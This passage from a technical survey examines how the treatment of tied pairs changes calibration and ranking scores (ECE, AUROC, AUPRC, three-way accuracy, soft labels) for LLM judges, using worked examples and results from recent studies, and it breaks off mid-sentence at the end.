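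Landesberg tested four judges, including GPT-5.2, that scored responses individually. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function made them match the quality labels better overall, but did not improve the choice between responses to the same prompt. This is expected, because an increasing function keeps the scores in the same order.

Stated confidence has improved on more general tests. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069, about half the 0.141 of Claude Opus 4.5, with almost the same accuracy (76.0% and 74.5%). The benchmark's main results don't include AUROC, but the Brier scores, where lower is better, show that the newer model's confidence is informative. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, while a constant confidence equal to its accuracy would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have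 scored with a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy. The chance-level AUROCs of verbalized confidence in the SCOPE experiments came from much older and smaller models, so they may understate how well a current frontier judge can rank its own verdicts.

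## What removing tied pairs does to the scores

Almost all the judge results so far come from test sets without tied pairs. Some researchers also remove pairs on which the judge reached no clear decision, which changes the scores differently.

### Human ties and judge ties

Whether a pair is removed as a tie depends only on the human labels, so every judge evaluates the same pairs. But a user can't filter new pairs this way, because they have no human labels yet.

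Removing judge ties, including contradictions between the two orders, requires only the judge's output, so a user can do the same with new pairs. This is a form of selective evaluation, and the share of pairs that remain is the judge's coverage. Accuracy on the remaining pairs means little unless coverage is reported too.

If the judge in the ten-pair example returned a tie whenever its confidence was below 0.80, five pairs would remain, four of them with correct verdicts. Accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.80, and coverage would fall to 50%. AUROC would fall from 0.667 to 0.500, because the two removed errors had low confidence and the remaining error, at 0.92, ranks above half of the remaining correct verdicts.

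### Why researchers remove tied pairs

ECE, AUROC and AUPRC all need each verdict to be either right or wrong. If people rated two responses as equal, a verdict that one is better isn't clearly right or wrong.

Tie labels can also be hard to trust. An annotator may vote for a tie because the responses are equally good, because each is better in some respect, or to finish quickly. Machine translation researchers, who test whether automatic metrics rank translations as people do, faced this problem long before language models became judges. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) explains why the organizers of the field's main annual contest left out human ties. At first, they didn't want to penalize a metric for small score differences between translations that people had rated as equal. Later, they kept only pairs with a large difference in human ratings so that they could rely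 on the order.

Coarse rating scales also create ties. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) used student essays rated from 1 to 6 and noted that two essays with the same rating may still differ by less than the scale can show.

An even split between voters is also an unreliable sign that two responses are equally good. If four people vote at random on two equally good responses, the votes split two to two with probability 6/16 = 0.375. The other 62.5% of such pairs get a winner and stay in the test set. If one response is better and each voter picks it with probability 0.7, the votes still split evenly 26% of the time, so removing ties also discards pairs with a real difference in quality.

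Deutsch and colleagues nevertheless think that removing ties is now a mistake in machine translation. Since 2020 the contest has used error counts from expert translators, which make ties more trustworthy. In the English–German data, 53% of pairs are tied, and in 40% of all pairs both translations have no errors. Removing tied pairs discards the evidence on whether a metric can recognize equal quality.

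Some datasets have no ties to remove because annotators had to choose. The equal pairs are still there, and *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that the labels can't show how many. Let π_A be the share of pairs on which A is truly better, π_T the share that are truly tied, and *a* the probability that a true tie gets the label A. The share of pairs labeled A is then

q = π_A + a · π_T.

If q is 0.6, A may be better on 60% of pairs and B on 40%, with no ties. But A could also be better on 40% and B on 20%, with the other 40% being ties that annotators split evenly.

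Scores on AlpacaEval, which used forced choices, are hard to compare with scores on MT-Bench, which allowed tie votes. AlpacaEval's "non-tied" pairs can include equal ones with an arbitrary winner, while removing ties from MT-Bench can take out more of its equal pairs. If a share t of a forced-choice test set is truly tied and the labels on those pairs are random, no judge's expected accuracy can exceed 1 − t/2.

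### Adding five tied pairs to the ten

Suppose the original test set had fifteen pairs, and researchers removed five because people had rated them as ties. The judge's confidences on those five were 0.97, 0.90, 0.83, 0.71 and 0.60. To put them back, the researchers would have to decide how much credit a verdict on a tied pair gets. The table shows the results for half credit and for no credit.

| Score | Ten non-tied pairs | All fifteen, half credit | All fifteen, no credit |
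|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.793 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.467 |
| Gap between them | 0.093 | 0.163 | 0.329 |
| AUROC | 0.667 | n/a | 0.589 |
| AUPRC, correct verdicts | 0.844 | n/a | 0.619 |

The judge's mean confidence is 0.802 on the tied pairs and 0.793 on the others, so on average it is no less confident when the responses are equal. If verdicts on tied pairs get no credit, the five tied pairs count as wrong along with the three wrong verdicts, and AUROC compares each of the 7 correct verdicts with each of these 8, for 56 comparisons. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in 14 of the original 21 comparisons and 19 of the 35 new ones, so AUROC falls from 14/21 = 0.667 to 33/56 = 0.589. The usual forms of AUROC and AUPRC require each verdict to be either right or wrong, so they can't give a tied pair half credit.

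ECE is too noisy to be very useful with so few pairs. With half credit and bins of width 0.1 that include their lower edges, it falls from 0.291 to 0.245, even though the overall gap grows. With no credit, it is 0.345. That becomes 0.425 if the bins include their upper edges instead, because two of the new confidences lie exactly on an edge.

On the ten non-tied pairs, a threshold of 0.85 gave a precision of 80%, with four of the five accepted verdicts matching the human preference. The same threshold also accepts two of the tied pairs, so when these are included, four of seven accepted verdicts, or 57%, match a human preference.

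Scores on non-tied pairs estimate the probability that a verdict is correct given that people would name a winner. A user who sees a new verdict with confidence 0.90 doesn't know whether they would. The probability that the verdict matches a human preference is the product

P(people name a winner | confidence) × P(verdict is correct | confidence, people name a winner),

and removing tied pairs leaves no data on the first factor.

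That factor can be well below 1. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) measured tie rates on Chatbot Arena for pairs of models with at least 200 votes that named a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of the model pairs had rates above 22.9%. Ties were more common between closely matched models, where the median was 21.1%. If a judge is right on 80% of non-tied pairs and a verdict on a tie counts as wrong, its accuracy on all pairs is 71% at the overall median tie rate and 63% at the median for closely matched models. Ignoring ties therefore causes the largest error for closely matched models, whose comparisons matter most for a leaderboard.

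Jung and colleagues may have seen this effect. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on 77.8% of their Chatbot Arena pairs, but on only 63.2% of pairs in Auto-J, another benchmark for judges. They suggest the drop is "potentially" because Auto-J also has a tie label. If GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of Auto-J's non-tied pairs and on none of its tied ones, a plausible tie rate of 19% would account for the whole difference. But the two benchmarks also contain different prompts and responses, and nobody separated the two causes.

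### When removal does little harm

A short formula shows how much the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on ties. Let t be the share of tied pairs, g the gap on non-tied pairs, c_T the mean confidence on tied pairs, and w the credit for a verdict on a tied pair. Then

gap on all pairs = (1 − t) · g + t · (c_T − w).

With half credit, the fifteen pairs give (2/3) × 0.093 + (1/3) × (0.802 − 0.5) = 0.163. Removing tied pairs changes little if ties are rare or if c_T − w is close to g. With half credit, c_T − w is close to g for a judge that is calibrated on non-tied pairs if its confidence on tied pairs is about 0.5. With no credit, the two can't be close for such a judge, because confidence in a choice between two labels is never below 0.5.

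With no credit for ties, AUROC on all pairs is an average of how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones and from tied pairs, weighted by the number of wrong verdicts and tied pairs. In the example this is (3 × 0.667 + 5 × 0.543) / 8 = 0.589. Removing tied pairs has no effect if confidence separates correct verdicts from both groups equally well. If a judge's confidence drops sharply on ties, removing them lowers its AUROC and can make the judge look worse than it is.

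In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ties were rare enough to ignore. Its three datasets each had 1,000 items with 100 annotator labels per item, and only 28 of the 3,000 items had an exact tie for the top label. Switching all 28 to the other top label changed the accuracy of a panel of nine judges by at most 0.7 points. Exact ties are unlikely with so many annotators, so this result doesn't show that ties can be ignored in datasets with one or two votes per pair.

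Removing ties can also be appropriate when a judge picks one of two responses to show a user. It doesn't matter which of two equal responses the judge picks, so accuracy on non-tied pairs measures what the user needs. This accuracy is also the right measure when exactly one response is correct, as in JudgeBench. It is not the right measure when the verdicts feed a leaderboard or a reward signal. A judge that always picks the longer of two equally good responses will favor models that write at length, and a test set without ties contains none of these verdicts.

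Model rankings seem to depend less on how researchers treat ties. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted each judge tie as half a win for each model. When it removed judge ties instead, the rankings on MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback did not change. In the paper's own dataset of 45 models, two pairs of models swapped places, and the average confidence interval widened from 0.185 to 0.195. For human ties, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared dropping them, splitting them evenly, and counting them all against one model. Under every rule, the margins between closely matched models were small, and telling the models apart would have taken thousands of votes.

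Brocai and Becker give a reason to expect this. In the Bradley–Terry model, which many leaderboards use, each item has a strength, and the difference Δ between two strengths sets the odds that one beats the other. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by |Δ|, so a reversal between nearly equal items barely changes it. Scores for confidence don't weight pairs by |Δ|. In ECE, a tied pair with confidence 0.97 counts as much as any other pair.

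### Gemma's accuracy with and without its own ties

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models as judges on passages from a web search benchmark. Each pair had two passages for the same query that human assessors had put in different relevance classes, so the human labels gave every pair a winner. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to choose one passage each time. Yu and colleagues recorded a tie if it chose different passages.

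| Judge | Right in both orders | Judge tie | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy without judge ties | Accuracy in a single order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.35% | 43.72% | 5.92% | 89.47% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.59% | 31.95% | 10.44% | 84.65% | 73.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.50% | 35.61% | 7.87% | 87.77% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.58% | 45.44% | 3.97% | 92.71% | 73.3% |

The figures for Gemma are consistent with each other, and the first three columns add up to 99.99%. Gemma made the same choice in both orders on 50.35 + 5.92 = 56.27% of the pairs, and was right on 50.35/56.27 = 89.5% of those. The last column isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the others. A judge that contradicts itself on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy in a single order is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the tie rate.

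Removing judge ties almost reverses the judges' ranking. Qwen has the highest accuracy without ties but nearly the lowest when ties count as failures, while Llama moves from last to first. When the responses are shown in only one order, the four judges' accuracies are within about two points of one another. Most of the variation in the published accuracies therefore comes from how often each judge contradicts itself and how those contradictions are scored.

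Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable when they express a decisive preference. This is true only of preferences that stay the same when the order of the pair is swapped. A user who runs only one order gets a preference on every pair, and more than a quarter of those preferences are wrong.

Confidence from one order would not have identified the contradictions. On about 75% of the tied pairs, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. Averaging P(A) across the two orders, as bidirectional preference entropy does, would work much better. If P(A) is above 0.95 in one order and below 0.05 in the other, the average is between 0.475 and 0.525, so these pairs would drop to the bottom of the ranking. Yu and colleagues argue that confidence isn't a useful signal of reliability, but they examined only confidence from single orders.

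### How removing judge ties rewards position bias

Removing judge ties can make a more biased judge look better. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a judge that votes four times on each pair, twice with the responses in each order. A response wins if it gets at least three votes, and an even split is a tie.

Suppose a judge votes four times on each pair, twice in each order, and each vote goes to the better response with probability 0.6 in either order. The better response wins 47.5% of the time, the worse one wins 17.9% of the time, and the rest are ties. Accuracy without ties is 0.475/0.654 = 73%. Now suppose the judge always votes for the better response in one order but does so only 20% of the time in the other. A single vote is still right 60% of the time on average, but the better response can't lose because it always gets at least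 two votes. It wins 36% of the time and ties 64% of the time, so accuracy without ties is 100%.

Feng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real votes from Qwen3.6-27B. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0 removed most of the randomness in its verdicts, and the share of even splits rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when these ties counted as failures and rose by 8.0 points when a coin toss decided them. With only 40 items, either change could be due to chance. The difference between the two changes, 9.84 points (95% interval 1.7 to 18.0), is half the increase in the tie rate and comes entirely from how ties are scored.

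Whether the extra ties are a problem depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. At temperature 0, Qwen's abstention rate was 14.7 percentage points higher and its rate of wrong decisions was 12.8 points lower. By these estimates, the lower temperature is better if an abstention is less than 87% as bad as an error. The uncertainty is large, and the data clearly support the lower temperature only if an abstention is less than about a sixth as bad as an error.

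### Different judges, different pairs

When researchers exclude ties from accuracy, judges with different tie rates are scored on different pairs. SESSE, a method from Apple, breaks a comparison into many small questions and takes the majority answer. In *SESSE*, Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) count an even split as a tie and exclude it from accuracy. They also asked the same models for an ordinary overall verdict on all 1,000 RewardBench pairs, which shows how hard the excluded pairs are.

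| Judge | SESSE tie rate | Ordinary accuracy where SESSE decided | Ordinary accuracy where SESSE tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.3% | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 2.6% | 88.0% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 94.5% | 69.5% |

SESSE's accuracy is therefore measured on only 787 pairs for Qwen and 965 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the missing pairs are harder than average for every judge. Lee and colleagues handle part of this well by comparing SESSE with ordinary verdicts only on pairs where SESSE did not produce a tie. But they also compare SESSE's 93.3% accuracy using Gemini 2.5 Flash with the 92.7% of RISE-Judge-32B, a judge fine-tuned for the task. If SESSE's ties were broken by coin toss, its accuracy would be 0.965 × 93.3 + 0.035 × 50 = 91.8%, below RISE-Judge. Both differences are about the size of the sampling error, so neither ranking is certain.

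Measures of agreement between judges have the same weakness. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports how often each of its eight judges answers "tie", because large differences in tie rates change their agreement with one another, even after a correction for chance.

Researchers could exploit such a rule deliberately. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this with a translation metric called Metric-X. The 2022 contest had about 15 translations of each source sentence. For each sentence, the organizers measured how well a metric's ranking matched the human one using Kendall's τ_b, then averaged the results over sentences. The formula is

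τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)),

where C is the number of pairs that the metric and people rank in the same order, D the number they rank in opposite orders, and T_h and T_m the numbers tied only by people and only by the metric. If the metric gives all the translations of a sentence the same score, C, D and T_h are all zero. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the software leaves the sentence out of the average.

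Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width buckets. Translations of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank, then often got the same score. Some sentences dropped out of the average as a result, and the average correlation rose by a large margin, although rounding had only removed information. Dropped sentences can distort comparisons even when nobody cheats. In the 2022 contest, different sentences were dropped for different metrics, so the published correlations came from different data.

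A judge's prompt can produce the same effect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested prompts that tell a judge to ignore citations and other signs of evidence. In one set of 100 pairs, both responses gave the right final answer, but one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete response in 91 pairs. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete response in only 2% of comparisons and called nearly all the rest ties. It almost never chose the incomplete response, so removing its ties would bring its accuracy close to 100%.

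### What a judge tie can mean

Some judge ties are correct. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), the DeepSeek judge compared a response with an exact copy 4,000 times. It declared a tie in 95.8% of cases and chose one of the two identical texts in the rest.

Zhao and colleagues also found ties that matched human uncertainty. In a second set of 100 pairs, one response was only slightly more specific than the other, and at least one annotator voted for a tie on 96 of them. With moderately strict prompts, the three commercial judges called 96% to 100% of these pairs ties. This is limited evidence that the judges track human uncertainty, since a judge that always answered "tie" would do as well.

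Other ties occur because the judge can no longer detect a real difference. On the set with missing evidence, people tied about 9% of the pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied 42% and DeepSeek V4-Flash tied 33% with the second-strictest prompt. Only 12% of Claude's ties and 15% of DeepSeek's were pairs that people had also tied, barely more than if the judges had picked pairs at random. Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost decisions by rewriting both responses in a standard form without citations and comparing those versions. This method used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary comparison.

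Coarse scores cause the same loss. Landesberg found that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when it rated responses one at a time from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs had equal scores. GPT-5 then compared the two responses directly in 3,662 pairs where the scores were equal but one response was better according to the reference labels. It picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so direct comparison recovered much of the missing information. Removing the tied pairs would have hidden this weakness of the scoring format and made the pairs look undecidable.

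Position bias is a third cause. Feng and colleagues examined 929 even splits from Qwen3.6-27B at temperature 0. In 905 of them, all four votes went to whichever response came first. These ties provide very little evidence about whether the two responses were equally good.

Position bias and small differences in quality often occur together. Brocai and Becker swapped the order of school texts that teachers had compared for readability. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs with the largest differences, but for only 66% of those with the smallest. Its contradictions were therefore mostly on close pairs, but 97% of them also favored the first text. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 46% of the pairs with the largest differences, and all its contradictions favored the first text. A contradiction from GPT-5.4-mini is therefore some evidence that two texts are close,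 while one from Gemma is mostly evidence of position bias.

### Reading an error bound from non-tied pairs

If the labeled pairs and future pairs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the thresholds that Badshah and colleagues fit guarantee an error rate among accepted verdicts of at most α, the user's limit. Their labeled pairs were all non-tied, so if future pairs include ties, the two sets are not exchangeable, and the guarantee covers only pairs on which people would name a winner.

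Let τ be the share of accepted pairs that are tied. If the bound holds on the rest, the error rate among all accepted verdicts is at most

(1 − τ) · α + τ · (1 − w),

where w is again the credit for a verdict on a tied pair. The table uses a certified limit of 10% and the two median tie rates from Chatbot Arena.

| Share of accepted pairs that are tied | Limit with half credit | Limit with no credit |
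|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 11.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| 21.1% | 18.4% | 29.0% |

Ties may make up a different share of accepted pairs than of all pairs. Suppose 20% of all pairs are tied, and a threshold accepts half of the non-tied pairs but only a quarter of the tied ones. Ties then make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 11% of the accepted pairs. If confidence is just as high on ties, the share stays at 20%. Removing tied pairs from the test set makes it impossible to tell which case is closer to the truth, or to measure the threshold's coverage in use.

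The simplest way to get a bound that covers ties is to keep them in the labeled sample and count any verdict on a tied pair as an error. The method of Badshah and colleagues allows this without changing its formula. It adds 1 − α for each accepted error and −α for each accepted correct verdict, and requires the total to be at most −1. With α = 0.10, it takes nine accepted correct verdicts to offset each accepted tie, so coverage could fall sharply, though not always to zero. On Auto-J, whose labels include ties, the cascade of Jung and colleagues could guarantee up to 80% agreement by abstaining on some pairs, compared with GPT-4's 63.2% without abstention.

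## Ways to score confidence with tied pairs included

The simplest way to include tied pairs is to keep ECE, AUROC and AUPRC as they are and report the tied pairs alongside them. Researchers can also let the judge answer "tie", or replace the single human label with the votes behind it. Both changes require more detailed data and make scores harder to compare with published ones.

### Reporting tied pairs next to the usual scores

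In this option, the paper keeps its scores on non-tied pairs and adds the tie rate, the distribution of the judge's confidence on tied pairs, and the scores on all pairs under the half-credit and no-credit rules. The additions need only the human tie labels and the judge's confidence on the tied pairs.

An AUROC can summarize whether confidence is lower on tied pairs. It is the probability that a random non-tied pair has higher confidence than a random tied one. In the fifteen-pair example, the non-tied pair has higher confidence in 25 of 50 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.5, and raising the confidence threshold does not reliably filter out tied pairs.

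ECE can count the judge's verdict on a tied pair as half correct. For AUROC and AUPRC, a researcher can enter each such verdict twice at half weight, once as correct and once as wrong.

| Score | Ten non-tied pairs | All fifteen, half credit | All fifteen, no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.467 |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.596 | 0.589 |
| AUPRC, correct verdicts | 0.844 | 0.734 | 0.619 |
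| AUPRC gain over accuracy | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The two rules give very different AUPRCs, mostly because accuracy, which is the baseline for AUPRC, differs between them. The gain over that baseline is nearly the same under both rules and well below the gain on non-tied pairs. The choice of rule here barely affects the conclusion that confidence is less useful once tied pairs are included.

When the rules disagree, the better one depends on how the verdicts will be used. Half credit suits a leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win for each model. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) uses this convention to estimate win rates. It labels each pair 1 if response A wins, 0 if it loses and ½ if the two tie, then uses the labeled pairs to fit a function that converts the judge's signal into an expected label. Averaging that function over new pairs estimates A's win rate. Giving no credit for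 ties suits a user who reads each accepted verdict as a claim that one response is better.

Tie rates are more informative when broken down by type of comparison. Sood's data include 49 pairs scored by GPT-4.1-nano, with GPT-5's scores as the reference. The judge scored 23 pairs as ties. Its accuracy was 84.6% on the other 26, or 68.4% on all 49 with half credit for judge ties. But the judge was right on all 18 of the non-tied pairs that involved a model labeled "unhelpful" and on only four of the other eight.

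### Letting the judge answer "tie"

In a three-way task, the human label is A, B or tie, and the judge chooses among the same three. A tie verdict is correct if the human label is also a tie. This requires tie labels and a judge that can return a tie with a confidence. ECE, AUROC and AUPRC keep their usual formulas and cover every pair, but a confident, correct tie now counts in the judge's favor, and the baseline for AUPRC is three-way accuracy.

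Deutsch and colleagues proposed a version of this accuracy for translation metrics. With C, D, T_h and T_m defined as before, and T_hm for the number of pairs tied by both people and the metric, it is

acc_eq = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm).

The denominator is the number of all pairs, including ties. In one example, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric 1 scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only mistake is to swap the last two. Metric 2 scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which breaks every tie. The six translations form 15 pairs, and people scored six of those pairs as ties.

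| | Perfect metric | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as people (C) | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Opposite order (D) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tied by both (T_hm) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tied only by people (T_h) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (C − D) / (C + D) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| acc_eq | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The formula (C − D)/(C + D) is the version of Kendall's τ that the translation contest used in 2013. It gives Metric 2 a perfect score, as do two other versions from past contests. The formula equals twice the accuracy on pairs that neither side tied, minus one. Judge accuracy therefore also misses errors involving ties when researchers remove both human ties and judge ties.

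Precision for ties, T_hm/(T_hm + T_m), is the share of the metric's ties that people also tied. Recall for ties, T_hm/(T_hm + T_h), is the share of human ties that the metric also ties. Both are 1 for Metric 1. Metric 2 never predicts a tie, so its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined.

A metric can get a respectable acc_eq while ignoring quality altogether. In the contest's 2022 English–German data, a metric that called every pair a tie would have scored 0.534, while the best real metric scored 0.605. A paper that reports three-way accuracy should therefore also report the human tie rate.

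Current judges miss many human ties. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested three judges on 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as ties, so a judge's tie rate is also its recall on ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 12.4%, 21.3% or 37.6% of the pairs ties, depending on which of three slightly different prompts it received. DeepSeek-V3.1 varied less, from 29% to 33%.

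The option to answer "tie" also reduced position bias on these pairs. When Gemini had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times, a difference of 14.6% of its choices. With ties allowed, the counts were 220 and 199, a difference of 5.0%. The paper reports 3.1% because it divides by all 672 judgments, including ties. For Qwen3-Next-80B, an 8.0% bias toward the second position almost disappeared, although the judge answered "tie" in only 32 of 672 judgments.

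### Tie calibration

A judge that returns only P(A) almost never gives both responses exactly the same probability. Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie calibration for metrics with this problem. It declares a tie whenever two scores differ by no more than a margin ε. To choose ε, it tries the score differences that occur in the data and keeps the one with the highest acc_eq.

For a judge, the difference is |P(A) − P(B)|, so the rule turns every verdict below a certain confidence into a tie. In the fifteen-pair example, the best margin is 0.20, which turns the two verdicts with confidence 0.60 or lower into ties. One of these pairs is a human tie, and the judge's verdict on the other was already wrong. Three-way accuracy rises from 7/15 to 8/15, but recall for ties is only 1/5. The improvement comes from a single pair, and the margin was the best of sixteen possible cutoffs on the same labels,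 so the improvement would probably not carry over to new pairs.

With thousands of pairs, fitting one number causes less overfitting, but the best margin still depends on how common ties are. Deutsch and colleagues fitted margins for the metric BLEURT-20 on one year's contest data and applied them to another's. For English–German, this changed acc_eq by about 2%. For Chinese–English, the margins did not transfer well, probably because the share of tied pairs rose from 23% in 2021 to 41% in 2022. If most pairs are ties, even a useless margin that ties every pair can score well. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) used tie calibration to evaluate GPT-4 as a judge on data with an average human tie rate of 0.557, so such a margin would have scored 0.557 on average.

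Deutsch and colleagues argue that fitting the margin on the test set is still fair, because every metric gets the same treatment. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, found a counterexample. They added random noise to GEMBA-MQM, a metric with few distinct scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores and added no information. Yet when human ties were rare, the noisy copy scored much higher than the original. With no human ties, it would have ranked second, and the original second to last. A margin of zero leaves almost no ties among continuous scores, but it can't remove ties between identical coarse scores.

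The same problem could distort comparisons between confidence signals, because token probabilities allow almost any margin while a share of five votes allows only a few. Fitting the margin on separate data prevents overfitting to particular test pairs, but Perrella and colleagues found that rankings then changed with the tie rate in the separate data. A user has to set the margin before seeing the labels, so the most realistic test is to fit it on separate data with a similar tie rate.

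Three-way accuracy also ignores the size of a difference in quality. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) used it to rank human annotations alongside automatic metrics. On English–German data from 2023, it placed two further rounds of human annotation fifth and eighth. The paper's alternative correlates differences in metric scores with differences in human scores over all pairs of translations of the same sentence, and it placed the human annotations first and second. A tied pair needs no special rule, because its human difference is zero. For a judge, P(A) − P(B) could replace the metric difference. But this correlation requires graded human ratings, is sensitive to outliers, and doesn't test calibration, since multiplying every difference by the same number leaves it unchanged.

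### Scoring against the annotators' votes

Tied pairs can be scored by using the share of votes for A as the label, often called a soft label. If ten annotators split five to five, the label is 0.5, and a judge that reports P(A) = 0.5 has predicted the vote exactly. The pair can therefore be kept without picking an arbitrary winner. Soft labels also preserve the difference between a 6–4 split and a unanimous vote.

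Scoring against majority labels can penalize a judge that correctly reports how much annotators disagree. Suppose annotators split 7–3 on every pair, and the judge always reports 0.7 for the response they favor. All its verdicts match the majority, so its accuracy is 1 and its ECE is 0.3. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) demonstrates this with about 1,500 items, each with 100 human votes on whether one sentence follows from another. A hypothetical classifier that reported the exact vote shares would have an ECE of 0.25 against the majority labels, worse than the 0.14 of a real classifier, RoBERTa. The items were selected because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the effect would be smaller on typical data.

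The same study shows that ECE can fall sharply while the match to the votes improves only a little. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. This matters for Simulated Annotators, which Jung and colleagues designed to reflect human disagreement but scored against majority labels. If the method had reproduced the vote shares perfectly, it would have looked underconfident when measured by ECE.

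Baan and colleagues measure distance with total variation, which for two labels is |P(A) − q|, where q is the share of votes for A. It needs no bins, but it does need many votes. If a pair is truly even and a judge reports 0.5, five random votes produce an average distance of 0.19, and 100 votes still produce 0.04. Squared distance is easier to correct. With m votes on a pair, chance adds q(1 − q)/m on average when q is the true share, and subtracting

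q̂(1 − q̂) / (m − 1),

where q̂ is the observed share, removes this amount on average. Two votes per pair are enough to apply the correction, though a precise estimate still requires many pairs.

ECE, AUROC and AUPRC can also treat each vote as a label, so a verdict for A on a 7–3 pair is correct seven times and wrong three times. ECE is then zero for the judge that always reports 0.7. AUROC and AUPRC can no longer reach 1, because no judge can predict which individuals will disagree with the majority. Suppose 90% of annotators agree on half the pairs and 60% on the rest. A judge that reports these shares exactly has an AUROC of 0.70 and an AUPRC of 0.84, where the AUPRC baseline is 0.75. Low scores may therefore reflect human disagreement instead of poor confidence estimates.

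### Training judges to match vote shares

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B to state the probability that response B is better. They compared two ways of using 50,000 votes. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and trained the model to state the share of votes for B. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one vote each and a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the vote was for B and 0 otherwise. As with the Brier score, the best strategy under this reward is to report the true share. The test set had 1,000 prompts with ten votes each.

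| Method | Gemma: squared distance | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: squared distance | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Fine-tuned, ten votes per prompt | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning, one vote per prompt | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

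Reinforcement learning brought both models closest to the vote shares. With it, Qwen also gave the same verdict after the responses swapped places on 90% of pairs, up from 50% with ordinary stated probabilities. Two simpler methods had a lower ECE on Gemma, although the paper describes its methods as better than the baselines on every metric. Temperature scaling, which takes far less computation than retraining, achieved most of the reduction in Gemma's squared distance.

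The main weakness is that Li and colleagues collected the votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas, rather than from people. Each vote was also a forced choice, so the judges never learned to recognize when voters agree that two responses are equal. On another dataset, PandaLM, the Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This tests its verdicts against human labels, but not whether its probabilities match human vote shares.

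### Calibrating repeated votes that include ties

Dadkhahi and colleagues use a judge's own repeated votes, including its ties, to predict the human label. The judge reasons and votes n times, half in each order. Let c_A, c_B and c_T be the numbers of votes for A, B and a tie. The method first computes

s = ½ ln((c_A + 1)/(c_B + 1)) and t = ln((c_T + 1)/(n + 1)),

so s measures the lead of one response over the other, and t rises with the share of ties. It then sets u = βs and η = η₀ + γt, and makes the probabilities of A, B and a tie proportional to e^u, e^−u and e^η. This is a version of the Davidson model, which extends Bradley–Terry to allow ties. Labeled pairs determine β, η₀ and γ.

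For example, suppose that of 12 votes, five are for A, one is for B and six are ties. If β = 2, η₀ = 1.5 and γ = 1, the probabilities are 0.52 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.42 for a tie. The verdict is A, although "tie" got the most votes. For a judge whose ties are more trustworthy, the fitted η₀ might be 2.5, and the probability of a tie would then be 0.66 for the same votes.

The parameters minimize the ranked probability score, which for these three labels simplifies to

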